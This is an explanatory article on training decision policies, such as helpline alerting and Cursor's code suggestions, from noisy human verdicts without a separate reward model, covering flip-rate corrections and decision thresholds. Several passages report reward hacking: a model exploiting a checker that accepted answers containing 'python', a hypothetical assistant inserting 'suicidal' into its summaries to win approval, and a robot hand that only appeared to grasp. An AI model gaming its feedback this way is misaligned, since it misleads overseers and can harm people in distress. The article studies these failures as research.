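# Learning ethical decision policies from noisy human judgements without a reward model

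## How an agent learns a decision rule from human verdicts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In most textbook problems the designer defines the reward in advance, such as a point for winning the game or a small penalty for each wasted step. This is seldom possible for ethical decisions. Few people could write a formula for when a tactful half-truth is acceptable, but most can approve or disapprove of what an assistant did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that train an agent on such judgements, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known version first trains a second model to imitate people's judgements, then trains the agent using that model's output as the reward. Other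 versions skip the second model and adjust the agent's behaviour directly from the judgements.

### States, actions, policies and reward

Suppose a phone assistant drafts replies for its owner. A friend asks why the owner missed dinner last night. The owner forgot. The assistant can draft a reply that tells the truth, apologizes vaguely, or invents a headache.

The state, s, is everything the assistant can observe before it chooses, including the message, the sender and what the owner has said about the evening. The action, a, is the draft. The policy, π, is the rule that maps a state to an action or, more often, to probabilities of actions, such as 50% for the truth, 30% for the vague apology and 20% for the headache. A policy usually has adjustable numbers, written together as θ. Some may be weights that set, for example, how much the friend's feelings count relative to the owner's privacy.

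The reward, r, is a number the agent receives after it acts. Here the owner supplies it by reading the draft and approving (+1) or disapproving (−1). A verdict is either one such judgement or a choice between two drafts. If the owner waits to judge the draft until the friend has found out about the headache, the verdict is outcome feedback.

Actions also change what comes next. If the assistant invents a headache, the friend may ask on Thursday whether the owner feels better, and the assistant then faces a choice it could have avoided. The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent's task is to find a policy that earns a high total reward over time, not just a good score on the first draft.

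### Two updates

Q-learning, which dates from 1989, keeps a running estimate for every pair of state and action. The estimate is the Q-value, Q(s, a): the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as it can afterwards. After each verdict the agent makes this correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The new state is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts relative to present reward. The step size α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one verdict can move the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward received plus the discounted highest Q-value in the new state, minus the previous estimate.

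Suppose the headache excuse has a Q-value of 0.2 and the owner approves it, so r is 1. The excuse leads to the awkward question on Thursday, where even the best reply has a Q-value of −0.5. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the bracket comes to 1 − 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.35, and the excuse's Q-value rises to 0.235. If the best reply on Thursday had a Q-value of +0.5, the same approval would have raised it to 0.325. Monday's lie therefore ends up with a lower value because of the trouble it causes on Thursday, even though the owner approved it.

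Q-learning changes an estimate of how good an action is. This changes behaviour indirectly, because the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally tries another at random. The random tries matter because the proof that Q-learning reaches the correct values assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof also assumes that the agent stores the values in a table. Real problems often have too many states for a table, so designers use a neural network instead and lose the guarantee.

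Noisy verdicts also bias the "max" in the formula upward. If all three drafts are worth zero and the estimates scatter around zero, the highest estimate will usually be above zero. The agent then overrates the state, even though the errors would cancel out in an average. A common remedy is to keep two separate sets of estimates, one to pick the best action and the other to value it.

A policy gradient skips the estimate and adjusts θ directly. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), builds the whole class of algorithms from one product: how good the outcome was, times the direction that makes the action more likely. In its basic form, with a baseline, the update is:

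θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

G is the return, the total reward that followed the action. When the only reward is a single verdict, G equals r. The baseline b is typically an average of recent rewards. The policy gives action a probability π(a | s) in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) lists the direction and relative amount to change each adjustable number in θ to make a more likely. As before, α is the step size.

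The update makes an action more probable if it brought more reward than usual and less probable if it brought less. An owner who approves nearly everything might give an average reward of 0.8. One more approval then counts for only 0.2, while a rare disapproval counts for −1.8. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, as Lambert shows, but it makes individual updates vary less. That helps a good deal with verdicts, which take only a few values and so give estimates that vary widely.

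The two updates also differ in the verdicts they need. Q-learning can learn from old verdicts on actions that an earlier policy chose. The basic policy gradient needs on-policy data, meaning verdicts on actions the current policy chose, so people have to keep judging as the agent changes. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability, which on-policy training tends to offer, and data efficiency.

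Ethical content enters mostly through r, since neither formula is itself about ethics, and research practice reflects this. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) sorted papers by which part of the learner they altered to get ethical behaviour. They list 22 papers under the reward function and 8 under the policy. Thirteen papers took their ethical standard from human experts' values rather than from a moral theory.

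### The usual three-stage route

For language models, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the standard pipeline, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022.

Developers first create a starting policy by taking a model that has learned to predict text and training it further to imitate good answers written by people. Imitation is limited because ideal answers are expensive to write and qualities such as tact have no single correct example. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write one.

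The next stage therefore collects comparisons and fits a reward model to them. A reward model is a separate trained model that predicts human verdicts and supplies the reward signal in their place. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

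Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing.

The formula already allows for errors by people who choose almost at random between responses of similar quality but rarely choose wrongly when one response is much better. It doesn't describe the errors of careless annotators, who get easy and hard pairs wrong alike.

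In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the policy against the reward model, usually with a policy-gradient algorithm called PPO that limits the size of each step. The policy does not simply chase the score. Training maximizes

average r(x, y) − τ × (distance from the reference policy)

where the reference policy is normally the one from the first stage, and τ sets the price of moving away from it. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the new and old policies give to the new policy's responses. The penalty does real work. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that without it language models often end up writing nonsense.

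### Three senses of "without a reward model"

The direct approach learns a policy from human verdicts without a separate reward model. However, the phrase "without a reward model" covers three different arrangements, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

The strictest methods learn no predictor of verdicts and use the verdicts directly to update the policy. COACH, from 2017, is one example. As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, it treats a person's feedback as a measure of how much better an action was than what the policy usually does, so the feedback takes the place of G − b in the policy gradient. Zhang and Ying (2024) also train no reward model in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. They have people compare the behaviour of a policy with that of a slightly altered copy, and use the answers to estimate which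 way to change the policy.

Q-learning on raw verdicts also counts as learning without a reward model, but it is a borderline case. If a decision has no later consequences, Q(s, a) settles at the average verdict on action a in state s, which is what a good reward model would predict. However, a person still supplies the reward, since each update uses a real verdict rather than a predicted one.

Another approach has an implicit reward but no separate reward model. The leading example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on stored comparisons in a single step. It replaces the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy's own probabilities, measured against the reference policy. Lambert warns that people often misread DPO as having no reward model, when it "is learning a reward model at its core". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*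 (2024) makes the same observation. If real choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, dropping the separate model does not fix the mismatch.

The loosest arrangement still uses a helper classifier for part of the process. In D2PO, a variant of DPO, a trained judge model labels the policy's newest responses, and the direct update then uses those labels. A designer might instead train a classifier to estimate the chance that a person will approve of an action, and let the agent act only when the estimate exceeds a set threshold. In both cases the learned predictor's mistakes can still affect the agent's behaviour, so the case against reward models applies at least in part.

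### Reasons to skip the reward model, and to keep it

The first complaint is that a reward model trained on limited comparisons can overfit to chance patterns in them. Zhang and Ying add that many different reward functions may explain the same verdicts, and some of these make it hard for an agent to learn a good policy.

The reward model learns from the starting policy's responses, but training then pushes the policy towards responses the reward model was not trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the resulting policy-gradient estimates are inconsistent, meaning they do not converge to the right value even with more data of the same kind. Retraining the reward model during the run, with extra weight on the examples most like the policy's current behaviour, improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. DPO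 is also partly affected, because it normally learns from stored responses by earlier or other models. Lambert gives this as the main suspected reason it performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons.

However, developers can inspect a reward model by testing it on its own before any agent learns from it. They can also reuse it, for example as a starting point for a related task.

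A reward model also saves human effort. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that once people have labelled some episodes, the agent can keep improving on episodes that nobody has judged. A policy gradient on raw verdicts needs new verdicts for every new batch of behaviour. This is probably reason enough to use a reward model for an agent that needs millions of trials, but it may not be for one that makes a few consequential decisions a day, which a user is willing to judge.

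### Four kinds of fault in verdicts

These methods all depend on human verdicts, which can go wrong in four ways: random flips, inconsistency within one person, disagreement between people, and systematic bias. Researchers often call all four "noise", but only random flips are noise in the strict sense of patternless error that cancels out as verdicts accumulate.

A random flip happens when the owner means to approve a draft but hits the wrong button or reads too fast. Casper and colleagues list boredom, fading attention and time pressure among the causes, and note that annotators who earn a fixed sum per item have a reason to work less carefully. If verdicts flip at rate f and the considered verdict on a draft is +1, the average recorded verdict is 1 − 2f. A flip rate of 20% reduces the average to 0.6 but keeps it positive, and the average of 100 verdicts will typically fall within 0.08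 of 0.6. The agent still learns the right rule, though more slowly. This holds only if the flips are independent of one another and occur at the same rate for all actions.

Response instability is a different problem. It is how often the owner reverses a verdict on the same draft in the same circumstances, despite paying full attention both times. For example, the owner may approve the vague apology on Monday and reject it on Friday. More verdicts will still produce a stable average, but it is an average of the owner's moods, and the owner may have no settled opinion. Preferences also drift over months and depend on context, so old verdicts can become outdated.

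Disagreement between people is easy to mistake for carelessness. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three large language-model projects, some between pairs of annotators and some between annotators and researchers. If two annotators agree 68% of the time, it could be because everyone holds the same view but flips 20% of their verdicts at random, or because nobody makes mistakes and a firm minority of 20% thinks white lies are fine. The average verdict is 0.6 in both cases, so a learner that sees only pooled verdicts cannot distinguish them. When it follows the majority, it may be recovering a view everyone shares or overruling a fifth of the people. Putting the same question to the same person twice would help, because a convinced dissenter tends to repeat the answer, while a random slip is unlikely to recur. Standard methods do not do this. They treat differences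 between evaluators as noise and adopt the majority's view.

Systematic bias is error that consistently goes in the same direction. Annotators may favour confident prose whether or not it is correct, or all miss the same flaw. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. In another, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using verdicts from people who watched two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it only appeared to be reaching for it. More verdicts from the same angle would not have corrected the mistake, because it came from the evaluators' view of the scene rather than from carelessness or disagreement.

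## A worked example: learning when to raise an alert

In this invented example, an assistant follows each conversation on a text helpline and can either alert a human responder, who then contacts the caller, or stay silent. Only alerts are reviewed. After each one, a reviewer reads the responder's notes and approves if the caller needed help or disapproves if not, so the verdicts are outcome feedback.

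The designers set a reward of b for an approved alert, −c for a disapproved one and 0 for silence. They choose b = 0.75 and c = 0.25. (Here b is a reward, not the baseline of a policy gradient.)

### From rewards to a decision threshold

Let p be the probability that the reviewer would approve an alert in a given conversation. On average an alert then earns

p·b − (1 − p)·c

Silence earns 0, so the assistant should alert whenever this average is positive. Rearranging gives

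p > t, where t = c / (b + c)

The number t is the decision threshold. With the designers' numbers it is 0.25, so one approved alert makes up for three disapproved ones. Only the ratio of b to c matters, so rewards of 75 and −25 would give the same threshold.

Although silence has a reward of 0, b can include the harm of a missed emergency, because b is the difference an alert makes to a caller who needs help. If a timely alert counts as 0 and a missed emergency as −0.75, the difference is still 0.75. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, start from four values, one for each combination of acting or not and being right or wrong. Their threshold depends only on two differences between those values, which are b and c here. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the underlying rule, which is to pick the option with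 the lowest expected cost.

Medicine uses the same formula. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good as 1/(1 + B/H), or H/(B + H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H the net harm of treating the healthy. The thresholds can be extreme. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy. Software can use such thresholds too, as in a deployed coding assistant that learned when to show suggestions.

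### How a greedy learner falls silent

Suppose many callers to the helpline have not slept for days and say that nothing matters, and reviewers approve 40% of alerts about them. An alert is then worth 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.15, so the assistant should always raise one for these callers.

Q-learning can find this out from the verdicts. If each conversation is a separate decision with no later consequences, the update shrinks to

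Q(alert) ← Q(alert) + α [ r − Q(alert) ]

Let α be 0.1, and let both Q-values start at 0. Silence always earns 0, so its Q-value stays at 0. The learner is purely greedy, so it always takes the action with the higher Q-value, and it alerts when the two are tied.

The first alert has a 60% chance of meeting disapproval. If it does, Q(alert) drops to −0.025 and silence looks better. The assistant will never alert such a caller again, because silence brings no verdicts that could correct the estimate.

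If the reviewer approves the first alert, Q(alert) rises to 0.075. Three disapprovals in a row would then lower it to 0.043, 0.013 and −0.013, and the assistant would again stop raising alerts for good. With a fixed step size, every run ends this way, because fourteen disapprovals in a row are enough to push the estimate below zero from any value it can reach, and such a streak will eventually occur. A learner that keeps a plain average of all its verdicts does better, but about 69% of its runs still end with no further alerts.

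The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) has a similar example, in which a greedy learner tries each action once and has a one-in-four chance of getting stuck on the worse one. Even if the helpline required ten alerts before letting the assistant choose, there would still be a 17% chance that the average was below zero by then. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reviews proofs that the probability of such failures stays substantial even after many initial samples.

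Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when this happens. A greedy learner can get stuck forever if there is a "decoy", an alternative world in which the inferior action would be the best one and would earn exactly what it earns now. For the helpline, one decoy is a world where reviewers approve only 10% of these alerts. Silence would be the right choice there and would still earn 0, so a silent assistant can't tell which world it is in.

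The same researchers also found that greedy learning can succeed when situations are varied enough and the learner uses one simple formula for all of them. A helpline assistant might keep raising alerts about callers in obvious danger, and the verdicts on those alerts would also improve its estimates for less obvious cases. This depends on the formula being roughly right, since the assistant would be applying what it learned from the obvious cases to the others.

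Learning only from the cases one acts on is a long-standing problem called "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this restriction can lead to more mistakes even when the verdicts contain no errors and at least one available rule is perfect. For some problems, the total number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit if the learner sees every answer, but grows with the square root of the number of cases if it must act to see the answer.

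### Exploration and who pays for it

The usual remedy is exploration, which means occasionally trying an action at random. On the helpline, exploration should only add alerts, since each alert produces a verdict to learn from. Withholding an alert at random produces no verdict and may leave someone in danger.

Exploration can be slow. Suppose the assistant has stopped raising alerts for these callers, except for a random 5% or so. If twenty of them write in each day, it raises about one trial alert a day. After 100 verdicts, the average reward will typically be within 0.05 of the true value of 0.15, which is enough to show that alerting is worthwhile. But over those 100 days, the assistant will have raised no alert for about 1,900 similar callers, of whom about 760 needed help.

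More trials would shorten this period but burden other people. If reviewers would approve only 10% of alerts for a group of callers, nine in ten trial alerts for that group send a stranger into a private conversation for no good reason. Slivkins and colleagues note that this burden may be unfair because the benefit goes mainly to future users. It hardly matters in a film recommendation service, but the designers of a helpline are experimenting on people in distress and ought to justify this as they would any other experiment.

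A gentler method is to favour alerting until many verdicts have come in, for example by acting on a high estimate of its value. The estimate must be raised generously, because *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) shows that learners which add only a small, fixed margin to their estimates still fail. Alternatively, reviewers could read a random sample of conversations in which the assistant stayed silent and say whether an alert would have been right. This gives verdicts on silence without alerting anyone, but the reviewers still read private conversations and have no responder's notes to help them judge.

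### One policy-gradient step

So far there has been one kind of caller. A more realistic policy weighs considerations that differ from one conversation to the next. Suppose the assistant scores each conversation from 0 to 1 for risk to the caller and for the cost to the caller's privacy, and computes

z = w₁ × risk − w₂ × privacy − h

π(alert) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each consideration counts, and h is a threshold that makes alerts less likely overall. A z of 0 gives a 50% chance of an alert. Because the policy is random, it explores without a separate exploration rule.

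When the assistant raises an alert, the policy gradient changes w₁ in proportion to risk, w₂ in proportion to −privacy and h in proportion to −1. The multiplier for each change is the product of the step size, the reward and 1 − π(alert). With a step size of 0.4 and a baseline of 0, an alert for a caller with risk 0.8 and privacy cost 0.5 gives a multiplier of 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.15 if the reviewer approves and 0.4 × (−0.25) × 0.5 = −0.05 if not.

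| | Before | After approval | After disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on risk, w₁ | 1 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Weight on privacy, w₂ | 1 | 0.925 | 1.025 |
| Threshold term, h | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Chance of alerting for this caller | 50% | 57% | 48% |

The approval lowered the weight on privacy, although the reviewer may not have thought about privacy at all. A verdict applies to the whole decision and doesn't show which consideration was decisive. The update also raises the chance of an alert from 33% to 38% for another caller with a risk of only 0.1 and the same privacy cost. Estimating the two weights separately requires verdicts on many different combinations of risk and privacy.

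Over many conversations of one kind, the average update to z is proportional to π(1 − π)(p − t), where π is the probability of alerting. The policy therefore learns to alert more often when p is above t and less often when p is below t, the same threshold as before.

The risk that the policy stops raising alerts also remains, in a milder form. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of two-action update for language models in *Rate or Fate?* and found that the speed of change depends on the square of π(1 − π). At a 1% chance of alerting, the helpline policy changes about 640 times more slowly than at 50%, and at zero it never changes again.

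### What flipped verdicts do to the threshold

Now suppose that reviewers sometimes record the wrong verdict, and let e be the flip rate. A conversation with a true approval probability of p then has a recorded approval probability of

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

The assistant compares this recorded probability with t. In terms of the true probability, it alerts when

p > (t − e) / (1 − 2e)

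| Intended threshold | With 5% flips | With 10% flips | With 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 | below 0: always acts |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 1 | above 1: never acts |

Scoring verdicts as +1 and −1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, the only threshold that doesn't shift when approvals and disapprovals are equally likely to be flipped. All other thresholds move further from 0.5. More data doesn't correct this, because the learner is correctly estimating the approval rate in the recorded verdicts, which include the flips.

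Flipped judgements do the most damage when the ethically right threshold is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the alert sends police to the caller's home, and the designers want 90% certainty first, so b is 0.1 and c is 0.9. If 10% of judgements are flipped, even a caller who certainly needs the police gets a recorded approval only 90% of the time. The average reward for alerting about that caller is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the assistant never gains by alerting. Now suppose a missed emergency is so serious that the threshold should be 0.05. With the same 10% of flips, alerting has a positive average reward for every caller, including those who certainly don't need help. In general, the threshold stops working once the flip rate reaches the threshold's distance from 0 or from 1.

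Flip rates are often unequal. A busy reviewer may approve needless alerts without reading the notes, but seldom reject a good one. Let e₀ be the share of disapprovals that the system records as approvals, and e₁ the share of approvals that it records as disapprovals. The learned threshold is then

(t − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

which matches the formula Natarajan and colleagues derive for classifiers. If reviewers wave through 20% of needless alerts and make no other mistakes, a threshold of 0.25 falls to 0.06. Even 0.5 is no longer safe and drops to 0.375. If they instead reject 20% of good alerts, 0.25 rises to 0.31.

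A 10% flip rate is plausible for this kind of work. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had three clinicians rate how chatbots handled suicide risk. They were unanimous on 74.7% of 450 ratings and split two to one on 25.1%. If these had been yes-or-no verdicts with independent random errors, the pattern would imply a flip rate of about 9%. But the three clinicians probably did not err equally often. The most senior one was in the minority in only 7 of the 113 splits, whereas equal error rates would predict about 38. A single flip rate for a team of reviewers may therefore be wrong for each of them.

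### Why language-model studies often find noise harmless

Several recent studies of language models seem to contradict this, because random errors in their rewards mainly slowed learning. Most concern mathematics or programming, where an automatic checker replaces the human verdict, for example by comparing the final answer with an answer key. Rad and colleagues add up the checker's two error rates, for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. In their analysis, a model still reaches the same final accuracy if the sum is below 1, and gets steadily worse if it is above 1. A small model trained on Python tasks with artificial errors showed the predicted change of direction.

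A language model in such training compares several answers to the same question, and the checker judges all of them with the same error rates. Flips therefore shrink the gap between good and bad answers but do not change their order. The helpline assistant instead compares an alert, whose reward contains errors, with silence, whose reward is exactly 0, so flips affect only the alert's reward. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) makes the general point that errors in rewards can change which policy is best.

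Even in mathematics, models tolerate only a limited number of errors in the rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, a Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics test with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. A Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped.

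Flips can also lower the final result when training penalizes distance from the reference policy, because they weaken the reward but not the penalty. The policy then ends up closer to where it started.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the designers know e, they can undo the shift by changing the rewards. They need two new numbers whose average, after flipping, equals the original reward. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, give the solution. For equal flip rates it is

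recorded approval: [ (1 − e)b + e·c ] / (1 − 2e)

recorded disapproval: −[ (1 − e)c + e·b ] / (1 − 2e)

With e at 0.1, a recorded approval is now worth +0.875 and a recorded disapproval −0.375. An alert that deserves approval gets it 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 0.875 − 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.75, as intended. The average reward for an alert that deserves disapproval is 0.1 × 0.875 − 0.9 × 0.375 = −0.25. The reward for silence stays at 0. Wang and colleagues also cover unequal flip rates and prove that Q-learning with the corrected rewards still converges to the right values.

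Another option is to leave the rewards unchanged and move the threshold. A true approval probability of 0.25 corresponds to a recorded probability of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3, so the assistant should alert when the recorded probability exceeds 0.3. This is the second of two methods that Natarajan and colleagues propose, and in this example it leads to the same decisions as the first.

The correction makes individual rewards vary more. For the callers with a 40% approval chance, the variance of the reward rises from 0.24 without flips to 0.38 with 10% flips and the correction. The assistant then needs about 1.6 times as many verdicts for the same precision. With 40% flips it would need 26 times as many, and at 50% the correction fails because it divides by zero. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for Q-learning, where the number of samples needed grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 −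 2e)².

Their experiments used simple games. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns +1 for every step it survives, up to 200. The experimenters turned some of these rewards into −1. Once more than half are negative, each extra step lowers the total on average, and an uncorrected agent gets the highest total by dropping the pole. At a noise level of 0.7, Q-learning averaged 56.6 without the correction and 177.6 with it. On five Atari games, the correction raised average scores a good deal, but at lower noise levels it sometimes lowered the score on an individual game.

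In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models learning school mathematics. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and divides by their spread. These two steps cancel the simple correction, so the researchers also had to change the division. In a test using a variant of GRPO without that division, they marked 20% of wrong answers as right and 30% of right answers as wrong. A small Qwen model scored 65.9% without the correction, 70.6% with it and 74.3% when trained without errors. A small Llama model gained almost 7 points when the errors came from a real reward model. Gupta and Joshi count this among the studies that rest on a single training run or a single pairing of model and judge, so the exact gains are uncertain.

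### Estimating the flip rate, and getting it wrong

In practice the designers don't know e. Wang and colleagues estimate it by collecting many rewards for the same action in the same situation and treating the majority as correct. They point out that this works only if the true reward is always the same. On the helpline it varies, because only some of the callers who write the same words need help. A recorded approval rate of 42% could come from a true rate of 40% with 10% flips, 37% with 20% flips, or 42% with none.

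The helpline would need to compare the ordinary reviewers' verdicts with reliable verdicts on the same alerts, perhaps from a panel that reads each case slowly. El Mansouri and colleagues give a formula for how many alerts are enough. If 10% of verdicts are flipped, about 1,370 alerts that deserved approval and as many that did not would suffice to estimate 1 − 2e to within 10%, with 95% confidence. This bound is cautious, but a small helpline might take years to collect so many. Asking reviewers to judge old cases again is easier, but it mixes careless slips with real changes of mind, and surveys on kidney allocation have found that people reverse their own moral verdicts.

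A wrong estimate of the flip rate moves the threshold again. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the intended threshold is 0.25. If the designers assume 5%, the assistant learns a threshold of 0.22, which is better than the uncorrected 0.19. If they assume 20%, it learns 0.31 and alerts too rarely. For language models, El Mansouri and colleagues show that a wrong estimate mainly changes the size of the updates. This does not hold for the helpline, because the error affects only the alerts and silence still earns 0.

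The formula also assumes that flips are random, given the verdict the reviewer would have reached on reflection. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, random errors did much less harm than errors a model could learn to trigger. In one arithmetic experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 86% to below 1%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes that the overall error rate poorly predicts the effects of such systematic errors.

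On the helpline, a reviewer might approve any alert whose summary contains the word "suicidal". An assistant that writes its own summaries could learn to include the word every time. Knowing that 10% of verdicts are wrong would not help much, because the share of wrong verdicts would grow as the assistant learned to use the word. Neither of the corrections for language models in the survey had been tested against this kind of error.

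### When b and c are wrong

The correction restores the threshold that b and c imply. That threshold may still be wrong. Designers often choose values like b and c without working out what threshold they imply.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) propose eight checks for reward functions. One is to find the level of risk at which the reward makes two options equally attractive, and ask whether people would accept that risk. They reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars, and most of the published reward functions failed the tests in the first three checks, which include this one.

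For the helpline, the check is whether three needless alerts are acceptable to reach one caller in need. Suppose the designers say they would accept nineteen. The threshold should then be 0.05, with b at 0.95 and c at 0.05.

Experts may disagree on the answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies with a shared rubric. Agreement was poor throughout and worst on suicide and self-harm, probably in part because the psychiatrists tolerated different levels of risk. In interviews, each explained their ratings by a coherent clinical approach, such as putting safety first or keeping the patient engaged, so averaging the ratings would give a threshold that none of them holds.

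The formula works if reviewers are asked whether the caller turned out to need help. If they are asked instead whether the alert was reasonable given what the assistant knew, they will already have weighed a missed emergency against a needless intrusion. Setting b at three times c would then count that tradeoff twice, and the assistant would raise an alert even if only a quarter of reviewers thought it reasonable.

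More data does not fix a wrong choice of b and c. For callers with a 15% chance of needing help, an alert is worth 0.15 × 0.95 − 0.85 × 0.05 = +0.10 with the rewards the designers should have chosen, but 0.15 × 0.75 − 0.85 × 0.25 = −0.10 with the rewards they did choose. After 25 verdicts, there is still a 7% chance that the average comes out positive by luck and the assistant correctly raises an alert. After 400 verdicts, that chance is below one in a million.

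Correcting for flips makes this slightly worse. With 10% flips and no correction, the learned threshold drops from the intended 0.25 to 0.19, which happens to bring it closer to 0.05. Correcting for the flips raises it back to 0.25, so the assistant also stops alerting about callers whose chance of needing help is between 19% and 25%.

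## A coding assistant that learned when to make suggestions

The rewards of 0.75 and −0.25 in the helpline example come from Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Its Tab feature guesses the programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer either accepts it with the Tab key or ignores it and keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes training the feature on these responses.

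Like the helpline assistant, Tab must decide whether to act or hold back, although code suggestions are not a moral matter. It learns to make this choice from people's verdicts, without a separate model to predict them, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Most research on ethical agents uses simulations, so Tab gives a better idea of how the method works with real users.

### Two ways to hold back a suggestion

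Sometimes it is impossible to predict what a programmer will type next, and then it is best for the assistant to suggest nothing. One way to do this is to train a second model to predict whether the programmer will accept a suggestion, and to hide the suggestion when the model's score is low.

GitHub Copilot, an older coding assistant, seems to have worked this way. In *copilot internals*, Thakkar (2022) reverse-engineered its editor extension and found a small logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. It had 11 features, including the programming language, whether the programmer accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor. A closing bracket lowered the score, since the line was probably finished. If the score was below 15%, the extension didn't request a suggestion from the main model. Jackson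 and colleagues guess that the score estimates the chance of acceptance, but they don't know what GitHub trained it to predict. GitHub (2023) reported that a small model of this kind cut unwanted suggestions by 4.5%.

This filter runs before a suggestion exists, so it scores the moment rather than the suggestion. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) proposes a more elaborate version for Copilot, in which a series of models estimate how likely the programmer is to accept a suggestion and hide those that aren't worth the programmer's time.

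Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to withhold some suggestions. In the company's simplified account, the rewards are the same as on the helpline, so Tab should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This is a minimum for each suggestion, so the average acceptance rate should be higher. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab could jump elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

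Tab therefore has no reward model in the strictest sense, since every reward comes from a real response. Jackson and colleagues presume that the model internally estimates the chance of acceptance, but they don't train that estimate separately or read it out. This makes Tab harder to adjust and inspect than GitHub's filter. GitHub could change its cut-off by editing one number, and Thakkar could see from the filter's weights that it favoured PHP over Python. Cursor has to retrain Tab to move its threshold, which nobody can read from the model's weights.

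### Fresh verdicts every two hours

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, which needs on-policy data, here programmers' responses to suggestions from the current model. Suppose Tab often suggests an extra line that logs an error, programmers usually reject it, and one update makes the suggestion rare. Training on the same rejections again would lower the suggestion's probability as though it were still common, perhaps even in the few places where programmers want it. The old data also wouldn't show whether programmers accept what the new model suggests instead.

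Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their responses before the next update. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per cycle, although many lead to no suggestion.

So many requests also make it much less likely that Tab will go permanently silent, as the greedy helpline assistant did. A situation that accounts for only one request in 100,000 still comes up 4,000 times a day, so a policy with a 1% chance of making a suggestion there would get about 40 verdicts daily. A helpline has far fewer conversations to learn from.

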